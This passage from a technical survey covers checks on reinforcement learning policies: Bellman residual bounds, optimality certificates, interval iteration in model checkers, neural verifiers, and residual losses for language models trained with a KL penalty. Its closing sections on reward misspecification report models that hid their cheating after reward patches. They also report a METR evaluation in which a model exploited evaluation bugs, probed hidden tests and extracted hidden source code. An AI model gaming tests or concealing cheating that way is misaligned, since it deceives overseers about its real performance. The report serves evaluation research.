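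At the fork, suppose again that s_L and s_R have identical features and must share a value v. The constraints require v ≥ 40 and v ≥ 59, so the smallest solution is v = 59, which gives U(s) = 58.41, exactly the optimal return. The bound therefore certifies that the right-going policy is optimal, even though the same features forced a residual of 0.095 on every ordinary critic and could not separate the two actions. Coarse features can also loosen the bound. If another state with a reward of 1 at every step shared these features, its constraint would raise v to 100 and the bound at s to 99.

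Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, describe the equivalent program for problems that minimise a cost, which produces lower bounds on the optimal cost. They credit de Farias and Van Roy with the first guarantees on approximation quality for any method of this kind, but question whether a program restricted to one-sided bounds is the right one. It may not be the right one for finding a good policy, since a program that tolerates some constraint violations might fit V* more closely. However, the solution to that program would need a correction before it could be used as a certificate.

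### Optimistic exploration

The linear program needs the transition probabilities. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute a bound while an agent is still learning them, in tasks with a fixed number of steps H. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the data so far and works backwards from the last step. For each state-action pair, it computes an optimistic value by adding a margin for uncertainty to the backup, and a pessimistic value by subtracting the margin. The margin shrinks as the agent revisits the pair. In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest optimistic value.

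With high probability, the optimistic value at the start is at least the optimal return, and the pessimistic value is at most the return of the policy about to run. Their difference is the certificate, which bounds the policy's regret without separate rollouts. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting more data until such a certificate falls below the practitioner's tolerance, and only then deploying the current policy.

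With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of the order of

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

apart from logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, the two terms are 40,000 and 1,000,000. This is a worst-case limit, but the second term grows with the square of the number of states, so the method suits only small tables.

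Dann and colleagues also give a version in which rewards and transitions depend on known background information, such as a patient's history. They simulated it for 4 million episodes on a problem with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, and changed the distribution of the background information halfway through. The policy's regret and the certificates both jumped. Their correlation was 0.94, although the algorithm never observed the regret. An operator could therefore have used the certificates to notice the drop in performance, even where they were much larger than the regret.

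### Giving the agent extra information

An agent that knows in advance how every random event will turn out can do at least as well as one that doesn't, since it can ignore what it knows. Its average return is therefore an upper bound on the optimal return. One can estimate this bound by drawing all the random outcomes in a simulator, finding the best plan for those outcomes, and averaging the plan's return over many draws. The original fork has no random events, so the bound there is exactly 58.41.

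When chance matters, the bound can be loose. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss and receives 1 if it is correct. The best expected reward is 0.5, but an agent that foresees the toss always gets 1. Subtracting a penalty for using foresight can close this gap. If the penalty is the reward the agent receives minus the reward it could have expected without foresight, it averages to zero for an agent that can't foresee the toss. For the agent that can, the penalty is 0.5, which reduces its reward from 1 to 0.5.

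In longer tasks, the penalty at each step is the sampled value of r + γV(s′) minus its expectation, for some critic V. The bound is valid for any V and exact if V = V*. This method avoids checking an inequality at every state, but it requires a simulator whose random events the operator can fix in advance, a way to find the best plan for each draw of those events (or an upper bound on its return), and a margin for sampling error in the average.

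### Interval iteration

Engineers use probabilistic model checkers to compute guarantees about MDPs, such as the highest probability that a system ever reaches a failure state. This probability is an undiscounted return with a reward of 1 for reaching that state. For years the standard algorithm was value iteration, which applies T repeatedly, starting from zero, and stops when two successive results are close. Each round changes the estimate x by T x − x, so this stopping rule tests for a small Bellman residual.

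With discounting, the earlier bound on the value error makes this rule safe. Baier, Klein and colleagues explain in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that model checkers usually work without discounting, because discounting would make little sense for a probability and would distort quantities such as running time or energy use. Without discounting, a small change between rounds does not bound the error.

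*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) demonstrates the failure on a row of 21 states. A process starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability. At each later step, it moves one state further out with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the middle, until it reaches either end and stays there. By symmetry, the probability of ending on the left is 0.5. After ten rounds, value iteration has counted only the path that goes straight to the left, with probability 1/1,024. No value changed by more than this amount in the tenth round, so the model checker PRISM, with a threshold of 0.001, stopped and returned 0.000977. With a threshold on the relative change, it stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198. It reported convergence in both cases. On a version with 41 states, Baier and colleagues got about 0.1943 from PRISM and 0 from another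 tool, MRMC.

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, *interval iteration*, runs a second sequence from above. This sequence starts at 0 in states that cannot reach the target and at 1 in all others. Every member U of the upper sequence satisfies U ≥ T U, and every member of the lower sequence satisfies the reverse inequality, so the true value lies between them. The algorithm stops when the two sequences are within ε of each other. On the row of 21 states, it took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

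The upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. In the "wait" or "finish" problem, it starts at 1 and stays there, because max(1, 0.5) = 1. To prevent this, the algorithm first finds groups of states in which the agent could remain forever and merges each group into one state. When it computes a maximum, it also deletes the actions that cannot leave the group. In this problem it deletes "wait", which leaves a value of 0.5.

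Baier and colleagues extended interval iteration to accumulated costs and rewards, for which 0 and 1 are no longer safe starting points. They derive initial bounds from how often a run can return to each state. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) offers another replacement for the old rule. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, however, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the 2018 pseudocode contains a mistake that shows up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They instead used a proof assistant to verify interval iteration down to the executable code, which rounds the lower sequence down and the upper one up so that rounding errors cannot push either past the true value.

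### Certificates that a separate program can check

A simpler safeguard is to have the solver output a proof along with its answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) does this for any MDP with finitely many states. To prove an upper bound on the probability of reaching a target, the solver outputs a table x, and the checker confirms that applying the Bellman operator once raises no entry, which is the inequality U ≥ T U with U = x. The check does not depend on how the solver found x.

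A lower bound needs more evidence, because x ≤ T x is not enough without discounting. Suppose "wait" stays in the same state, "finish" reaches the target with probability 0.5, and someone claims that the best probability of reaching the target is at least 0.7. The claim satisfies the inequality, because "wait" keeps the value at 0.7 and max(0.7, 0.5) = 0.7. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a second table with an upper limit on the number of steps to the target, counting only actions whose expected next value is at least the claimed value. "Finish" doesn't qualify, because 0.5 is below 0.7, and "wait" never reaches the target, so the number of steps is infinite and the checker rejects the claim. If the claim is 0.5 instead, "finish" qualifies and can reach the target in one step, so the checker accepts it.

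Upper bounds on expected rewards sometimes need the second table as well. Chatterjee and colleagues mainly study the convention that a run has infinite reward if it never reaches the target. Under this convention, a finite upper bound on the maximum expected reward must be accompanied by evidence that every policy has some chance of reaching the target.

They added certificates to the model checker Storm and tested it on 447 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per problem. At least one of two methods solved and certified 396 of them, with upper and lower bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. Generating the certificates usually took less than a minute for problems with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time above 10 million states. They also wrote a separate checker and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It usually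 needed less than 30 seconds for problems with up to a million states.

Many certificates from ordinary floating-point interval iteration were invalid because tiny rounding errors violated the inequalities. Directed rounding and mixing each new value with a small share of the old one both helped. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new code. The formal proof does not cover the step that builds the MDP from an engineer's description, so a mistake in that step would produce a correct certificate for the wrong system.

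### Unvisited states

The inequality has to hold at every state the optimal policy could visit. Since nobody knows that policy, in practice this means every state any policy could reach, including states missing from the logs and rollouts.

For example, let U be 41 at s_L, 40 at s_R and 40.59 at s. The inequality holds at s and s_L, but at s_R it fails by 0.19, because the backup is 0.59 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.19. An operator who never checks s_R would compute a gap of 40.59 − 39.6 = 0.99 for the left-going policy, which falls 18.81 short of optimal. A single rollout to the right would expose the error, because it earns 58.41, more than the claimed upper bound of 40.59. More rollouts of the left-going policy would not expose it.

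Random spot checks give a weaker guarantee. If 30,000 independently sampled states contain no violation, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 0.01 per cent of states, weighted by the sampling distribution, violate the inequality. But the optimal policy may spend a much larger share of its time in those states, up to almost 10 per cent with a concentrability coefficient of 990, as in one of the fork logs.

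The network of 30 machines has about a billion states, a hundred times the number at which Storm usually ran out of time. The elimination algorithm described earlier can check the inequality without listing the states, but it generally can't when U is a neural network. In that case, someone has to prove the inequality over whole regions of states at once.

### Neural networks and continuous states

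Most of this work concerns Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for proving that a controlled system is safe. Its value function satisfies a differential equation that is the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. The solution identifies the states from which the worst possible disturbance could force the system into an unsafe set. Solving the equation on a grid is feasible only in low dimensions, so newer methods train a neural network to approximate the solution.

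*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) checks such a network with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches the whole continuous range of states and times for a point where the network is not accurate enough. If it finds one, further training corrects the network around that point and the search starts again. If it proves that no such point exists, the error bound holds throughout that range, including at states not sampled in training, and gives guaranteed inner and outer limits on the unsafe region.

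A general-purpose alternative is α,β-CROWN, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies to control problems. The program computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on an expression over a box of states. To prove U ≥ T U, one would use it to compute a lower limit on U − T U. If that limit is at least zero, the inequality holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box and checks each part. According to the paper, many earlier methods depended on a special structure in the system or scaled poorly to higher dimensions.

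With splitting, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six. At a million boxes per second, checking them all would take a hundredth of a second for two variables and more than eleven days for six. A verifier that splits only where its limits are too loose needs far fewer boxes, so its running time depends heavily on how much slack the network leaves in the inequality.

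Training can increase that slack. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) searches for states that the network wrongly treats as safe and uses them to fine-tune it. On every benchmark tested, the certified region grew and certification became faster. The search estimates where violations lie, and it described the failures more precisely than standard adversarial attacks, which look for individual bad inputs.

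*ConDR* (2026) addresses how loose bounds become when a network is corrected after training. A neural solution is exact only if its residual is zero over the whole domain, and existing error bounds enlarge the region treated as unsafe according to the largest violation anywhere. Shifting a critic by b/(1 − γ) has the same drawback, since a large violation at one state loosens the bound at all the others. *ConDR* instead trains the network towards a subsolution, a function that satisfies an inequality in place of the equation, so that its errors are conservative.

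These methods need the system's equations of motion, or at least guaranteed bounds on them. A log of transitions alone is not enough to compute T U at an unvisited state, and no verifier can supply the missing dynamics.

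## Applying the check to language models trained with a KL penalty

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. The state and action together determine the next state. If the reward is deterministic too, as when a program compares the final answer with a known solution, a single response gives exact residuals without double sampling. The need for double sampling returns if the model talks to a user or calls a search engine partway through, because the replies can vary.

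Many training methods keep no critic, so there is no value function to test. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. But many developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. With this penalty, the optimal policy has a formula, and the model's own probabilities can be used in place of a critic.

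### The optimal policy in closed form

For a prompt x, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses y from π, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale them to sum to 1:

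π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r = β log Z + β log(π*/π_ref), and substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is largest when the last term is zero, which happens only at π = π*. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity.

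The same substitution works for a single response. Define its penalised reward as

c(y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)).

If π is optimal, c(y) equals β log Z for every response. Conversely, if c(y) is the same for every response, π is a constant multiple of π*. Both sum to 1, so they are equal.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies A's probability by exp(2), or about 7.39, before rescaling.

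| Response | Reward | Optimal probability | c under the optimal policy | Tested probability | c under the tested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.881 | 0.717 | 0.6 | 0.909 |
| B | 0 | 0.119 | 0.717 | 0.4 | 0.112 |

The tested policy fails the check because its two values of c differ. A has the higher c because the policy chooses it too rarely. The average of c under the policy is the policy's objective value, 0.6 × 0.909 + 0.4 × 0.112 = 0.590, which is 0.127 below the optimal 0.717.

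Comparing c between responses does not require Z, which can be very hard to estimate because rare responses with high rewards dominate the sum. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples at β = 0.1. If c varies by at most w over all responses, the shortfall is at most w²/(8β). This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, because Z is the average of exp(c/β) under π. Here w is 0.797 and the bound is 0.159, not far above the actual shortfall of 0.127.

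A policy that passes this test is optimal for the penalised objective, but it may not earn the highest reward. The optimal policy in the example still chooses the worthless response 11.9 per cent of the time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods omit the penalty, and the formula does not apply to models trained that way.

### Why this is a Bellman residual

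With a KL penalty, a soft maximum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. The optimal value V of a partial response s satisfies

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/β),

where the sum runs over the next token a, and s′ is the text after adding it. The optimal policy gives each token a probability proportional to its term in this sum. Taking logarithms again,

V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

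For any other policy or value function, the left side minus the right side is the residual for that token. The residuals for a whole response add up to V(x) − c(y), where V(x) is the value of the prompt. The intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So c is constant exactly when some choice of V(x) makes the total residual zero for every response.

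### Responses missing from the sample

The proof requires c to be constant over all responses, but an auditor sees only a sample. Suppose a policy chooses A with a probability of one in a million and B otherwise. A sample of 1,000 responses will almost certainly contain only B, so c will be −0.347 throughout the sample even though the policy falls short of the optimum by 1.06. Sampling A even once would reveal the problem, since its c is about 7.56.

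This is another case of the coverage problem. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out that language models give every token a non-zero probability, so no response is strictly impossible, but a response can still be too rare to find. In this example, sampling from the reference model would help because it chooses A half the time. On a hard mathematics problem, however, both models may almost never produce a correct answer.

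### Training on the residual

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues introduced this approach, called path consistency learning, before modern language models, in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They reward the policy for randomness, which works like a KL penalty towards a policy that acts at random. They prove that, in this setting, the token equation above holds along any sequence of actions for the optimal policy. They also prove that if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation at every state and action, both are optimal. Training minimises the squared residual over short stretches of experience, which may come from the current policy, older policies or an expert.

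They tested the method on a decision tree of depth 20 and on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding strings of digits. It matched a standard actor-critic method on some of the easier tasks and clearly beat it on the harder ones. It also beat a version of DQN on every task. Adding ten expert runs to the stored experience considerably improved the results on the hardest tasks.

**Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM).** Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, apply the idea to whole responses. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. TBRM treats the logits as action values, so one network is both policy and critic. It then squares the sum of the residuals over a response, which requires only the final reward. The shortfall in the penalised objective is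 at most

2β × the larger of |E_π[total residual]| and |E_π*[total residual]|,

with the residual in units of β. As in the earlier bound with two averages, the one under the optimal policy cannot be measured.

For a finite number of responses n, the bound on the shortfall is of the order of

√(HC(β²ε + H²d/n)),

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of tokens in a response, d the dimension of the model class, ε the amount by which training misses the lowest possible loss, and C a coefficient that requires the data to cover every policy in the class. The theorem assumes realizability but not Bellman completeness, because deterministic transitions remove the variance that a helper class would otherwise have to estimate. The numbers are still far out of reach. With 2,048 tokens, C = 1 and d equal to 7 billion parameters, a bound of 1 would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ responses, ignoring constants.

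Two Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with β = 0.002. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average over all six benchmarks in the paper.

| Method | Responses per prompt | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 10.6 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
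| PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 45.4 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common method that trains a separate critic. TBRM's accuracy advantage is about one point on average, and with one response per prompt it used a third less memory than PPO. The theorem covers data from any policy, but each training batch came from the current model, so these scores provide little evidence about learning from other data.

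A low TBRM loss does not mean that the model's logits are accurate values either. Adding a constant to every logit at a point midway through a response changes the implied value there, but not the probabilities or the loss. The policy can therefore be optimal for the penalised objective even if the logits give the wrong value at every intermediate state.

**ShiQ** (Clavier and colleagues) uses a separate squared residual for the part of the response from each token onwards, which constrains the intermediate values as well. It also corrects a fault in the obvious way of reading values from logits. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal, but its raw logits generally have a non-zero residual because an arbitrary constant in the logits is counted as part of the value. ShiQ therefore measures values relative to those of the reference model, which makes the reference model's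 residual zero in this case.

Clavier and colleagues prove that if the data contain exactly the prompts and responses that are possible under the reference model, the only minimiser of the ShiQ loss gives the optimal policy. No finite dataset meets this condition for long responses, and the theorem gives no convergence rate for smaller datasets. In a 5 × 5 grid world with an intermediate reward of 4 and a final reward of 3, only ShiQ consistently collected both. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. On data about helpfulness and harmlessness, ShiQ earned about the same reward as a method that compares pairs of responses. It earned more than the other methods on BFCL-V3, a test of calling software functions over several turns.

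### Successors in 2026

Newer methods mostly change how they estimate the prompt's value. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, estimate it from a group of G responses as

V̂(x) = β log[(1/G) Σ exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β)],

and train the model to make c(y) equal to this estimate. For rewards of 0 and 1, the estimate converges to the true value as G grows, provided the sampling model has some chance of solving the prompt. With small groups, the coverage problem reappears. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, all of 8 responses fail about 92 per cent of the time. V̂ is then zero, and a model that hasn't moved from the sampling model has a residual of zero on all eight.

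The OAPL method outperformed a version of GRPO on three 2025 mathematics competitions (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO). On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it matched or beat the public model DeepCoder with about a third as many training responses. The sampling model could be as many as 400 updates behind the model being trained. However, OAPL uses this sampling model as its reference and replaces it periodically, so the final model need not be optimal relative to the original reference.

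Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, use the same whole-response residual under the name trajectory balance. An earlier method, *FlowRL* (2025), trained a small extra network to estimate log Z. When Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy rose from 35.6 to 36.2 per cent, so the network seemed to contribute nothing useful. GFlowRL replaces the network with the average of c over a group of responses. Its 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 144 points above FlowRL's model of the same size.

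A policy with zero loss in this scheme has the optimal form, but the paper does not claim that training will find it. GFlowRL also divides each log-ratio by the response's length, which shifts the optimum when lengths differ. An auditor who used the undivided formula for c could therefore find that c varies even if training had worked perfectly.

The smallest of these studies, Li's (2026) *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, combines TBRM's loss with one that subtracts the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 74 to 84 per cent. The share solved at the first attempt rose only from 55 to 56 per cent, but reached 64 per cent when Li also relabelled failed attempts as solutions to the numbers they had reached.

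### Auditing a finished model

These papers use the residual as a training loss, and none reports using it to audit a finished model. Other researchers may have done so. The benchmark scores above measure task performance, so they give no evidence about how well such an audit would work.

An audit would need the final model, the reference model, the reward function and the value of β used in training. The auditor would sample responses from both models and compare c across responses to the same prompt. Using c directly avoids the arbitrary constants in the logits. The probabilities should come from the software that will run the model, because Ritter and colleagues report that training and inference programs can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights. Sampling settings also matter. Yuan and colleagues evaluated three of their six benchmarks at temperature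 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, so the policy differs from the one in the training loss.

At the small β used for TBRM, the check would add little to a count of correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, β = 0.002 scales down the log-ratios so much that c differs by about 1 between the two answers unless their log-ratios differ by hundreds. The check would therefore fail on almost any prompt whose sample contains both correct and wrong answers. It could pass on a prompt where every sampled answer was wrong, even though the optimal policy at this β would be right more than 99 per cent of the time on any prompt that the reference model solves with a probability above 10⁻²¹⁵.

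An upper bound works better here, as it did for the certificates in the previous section. The KL penalty is never negative, so with rewards of at most 1 the optimal objective cannot exceed 1. The shortfall is therefore at most 1 minus the average of c over the model's own responses. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and has a KL divergence of 20 from the reference. The average is then 0.9 − 0.002 × 20 = 0.86, so the shortfall is at most 0.14, plus a margin for sampling error. This bound holds even if the sample misses every better response.

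## From the coded reward to the intended reward

The residuals, bounds and certificates in the earlier sections all use the coded reward. If that reward is wrong, a policy can pass every check and still fail to achieve the intended reward. One line of algebra shows why, and how much of the guarantees still holds when the coded reward is only slightly wrong.

### The reward that a critic implies

Take any table of action values Q and define

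r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

This is the optimality equation solved for the reward instead of the values. With r_Q as the reward, the backup of Q equals Q, so Q has zero residual and is the optimal value function. Every critic is therefore the optimal value function for some reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses this to construct rewards that make chosen policies optimal. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves the version for a fixed policy, where an average over next actions replaces the maximum and each Q corresponds to exactly one reward.

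Under the coded reward r, the optimality residual of the same critic is

Q − T Q = Q − r − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] = r_Q − r.

The residual is the reward that the critic implies minus the reward that someone supplied. The misleading critic values s_L at 50 and s_R at 49, which implies rewards of 0.50 and 0.49 in those states. Its greedy policy goes left, which would be correct if those were the rewards. The coded rewards are 0.40 and 0.59, so the residuals are +0.1 and −0.1.

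Suppose the coded 0.59 is a mistake and the designers place no value on the right-hand state. Training produces a perfect critic for the coded reward.

| State | Implied reward | Coded reward | Intended reward | Residual with the coded reward | Residual with the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_L | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| s_R | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |

The policy goes right and earns 0 under the intended reward, when going left would have earned 39.6. A certificate does not reveal this loss either. The upper bound of 59.4 from the certificate section and the measured return of 58.41 both use the coded reward, so their difference limits regret to 0.99 only under that reward.

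A second team might write the same code and want the 0.59. Both teams would have the same critic, log, rollouts and certificate, so any calculation from these would give them the same answer, although one team's policy is optimal and the other's is worthless. Telling the cases apart requires information about what the designers want.

*Inverse Preference Learning* trains Q on people's preferences and computes the reward from Q. The evaluation residual for that reward is therefore zero by definition, however badly the preference data reflect what people want, so it gives no evidence that the policy achieves the intended reward.

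### How much of the guarantee carries over

Suppose that the coded and intended rewards differ by at most δ at every state-action pair. A policy's return under one reward then differs from its return under the other by at most δ/(1 − γ). Write J_c and J_i for the coded and intended returns, π for the policy under test and π_i for the best policy under the intended reward. The intended regret splits into three parts:

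J_i(π_i) − J_i(π) = [J_i(π_i) − J_c(π_i)] + [J_c(π_i) − J_c(π)] + [J_c(π) − J_i(π)].

The middle part is at most the coded regret, and each of the other two is at most δ/(1 − γ). So

intended regret ≤ coded regret + 2δ/(1 − γ).

At δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the addition is 10. Xu proves the related result that the optimal action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ) and describes it as standard in dynamic programming.

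The bound is nearly attainable. If the coded reward is 0.495 at both ends of the fork and the intended rewards are 0.40 and 0.59, δ is 0.095. A policy that breaks the tie by going left has no coded regret but an intended regret of 18.81, against a bound of 19. The critic that valued both ends at 49.5 gave the same numbers because of the identity above. A critic with residuals of at most ε under the coded reward has residuals of at most ε + δ under the intended one, so a reward error does the same damage as a residual of the same size.

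The designers would have to get the reward right to within 0.005 at every state to keep the addition below 1 at γ = 0.99. For the travel assistant that earns 1 for any booking, the difference between a good price and a bad one is probably worth far more than 0.005. When the right-hand state is worth 0 instead of 0.59, the bound on the addition is 118, which exceeds the largest possible return.

A maximum over all states is again pessimistic, and averages are more informative. Writing d_π and d_i for the occupancies of π and π_i, the first and last parts of the split add up to exactly

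{ E over d_π of [r_c − r_i] + E over d_i of [r_i − r_c] } / (1 − γ),

where r_c and r_i are the coded and intended rewards. The first average measures how much the code overpays the policy that was trained. People can estimate it by scoring the policy's own runs. The second measures how much the code underpays the policy that the designers would have preferred. Like the earlier underestimation term, it requires runs of a policy that nobody has. In the fork with the worthless right-hand state, the first average contributes 58.41 and the second nothing. The middle part of the split is 39.6 − 58.41 = −18.81, and the sum is the actual loss of 39.6.

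These bounds concern returns, and behaviour can change much more abruptly. Xu proves that if two actions tie for best at some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only optimal choice. Suppose the coded reward is 0.40 at both ends of the fork, the designers value only the left end, and the policy happens to go left. Adding 0.01 to the coded reward for going right makes that the only optimal choice. Switching to it raises the coded return by 0.01 and lowers the intended return by 39.6.

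Xu argues that different behaviours often earn the same reward in language models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation earns the same as a shortcut with an invented justification. A small extra reward can make the intended behaviour score higher, but Xu also discusses experiments in which patching the reward led a model that had cheated openly to conceal its cheating. Adding an entropy term makes the policy change gradually with the reward, but also makes its behaviour more random.

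### Reward differences that leave the best policy unchanged

A large difference between two rewards can also be harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions are

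[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials after the first cancel, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from s₀ changes by this amount, so no policy's regret changes.

For the fork, let Φ be the optimal value of each state, which is 58.41 at s, 40 at s_L and 59 at s_R. The shaped reward is then 0 for taking R or staying at either end, and 0.99 × 40 − 58.41 = −18.81 for taking L. The agent now receives the penalty for the mistake immediately, instead of through lower rewards later.

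The original critic fails a Bellman check against this shaped reward, with a residual of 18.81 at (s, L), although its greedy policy is still optimal. With δ = 18.81, the bound would allow 3,762 of additional regret, but the true addition is zero. Subtracting Φ(s) from every action value repairs the critic, as *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) shows for agents that choose actions with soft probabilities. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the actions in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose initial action values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards, so shaping acts like an initial estimate of the values.

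Other additions to the reward are riskier. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for each step towards a goal, loses nothing for stepping back, and earns 1 on arrival, which ends the run. From two steps away, going straight to the goal gives a discounted return of about 1.19 at γ = 0.99, while stepping forwards and backwards forever gives about 5.03. With a potential-based addition, the agent would lose reward for each step back.

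Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive constant and shifting them by a constant, potentials are the only additions that are safe in every environment. Others may be safe in a particular environment. For example, raising the reward at s_R from 0.59 to 0.70 leaves right optimal at the fork, but if there were a third branch with a reward of 0.65, the same change would make right optimal instead of that branch. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

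### Learned reward models

When designers cannot write down a reward, they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to predict the reward from human judgements. This model supplies r in the Bellman equation. Its error on held-out judgements can underestimate δ, because that error is averaged over data like the training data, while the policy favours actions with high predicted reward, where the error may be larger.

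Suppose a reward model predicts 0.59 at s_R, where the designers' value is 0, and is exact everywhere else. If s_R makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the mean squared error is only 0.00035, but the optimised policy still goes right and loses 39.6. As with the average residual, a smaller share of s_R in the data would reduce the error without changing the loss. No threshold on the average error can therefore guarantee low regret unless something is known about the data's coverage. With the share fixed at 0.1 per cent and the model exact elsewhere, a mean squared error below 0.00016 would guarantee low regret, because the prediction at s_R would have to be below 0.40.

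*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's return using the same two quantities: the reward model's squared error on its training data, and a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from those data. The theorem requires the data to include everything the policy can produce, but it doesn't assume that the reward model is accurate everywhere.

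A KL penalty slows the move away from the data, but this protection can vanish quickly as the penalty weight β falls. Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's responses is bad, and that the reward model scores these bad responses at 1 while people would score them at 0. Both would score every other response at 0.5. The reward model's mean squared error is then one in a million. The optimal policy gives a bad response about 2 per cent of the time at β = 0.05 and 99.8 per cent of the time at β = 0.025. It satisfies the soft Bellman equation exactly in both cases. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues against judging reward models by prediction error because training exponentiates the learned reward. It instead evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it induces.

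### One set of runs under two scoring rules

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how far a score can diverge from the intention behind it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete software tasks that the model completes half of the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

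| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
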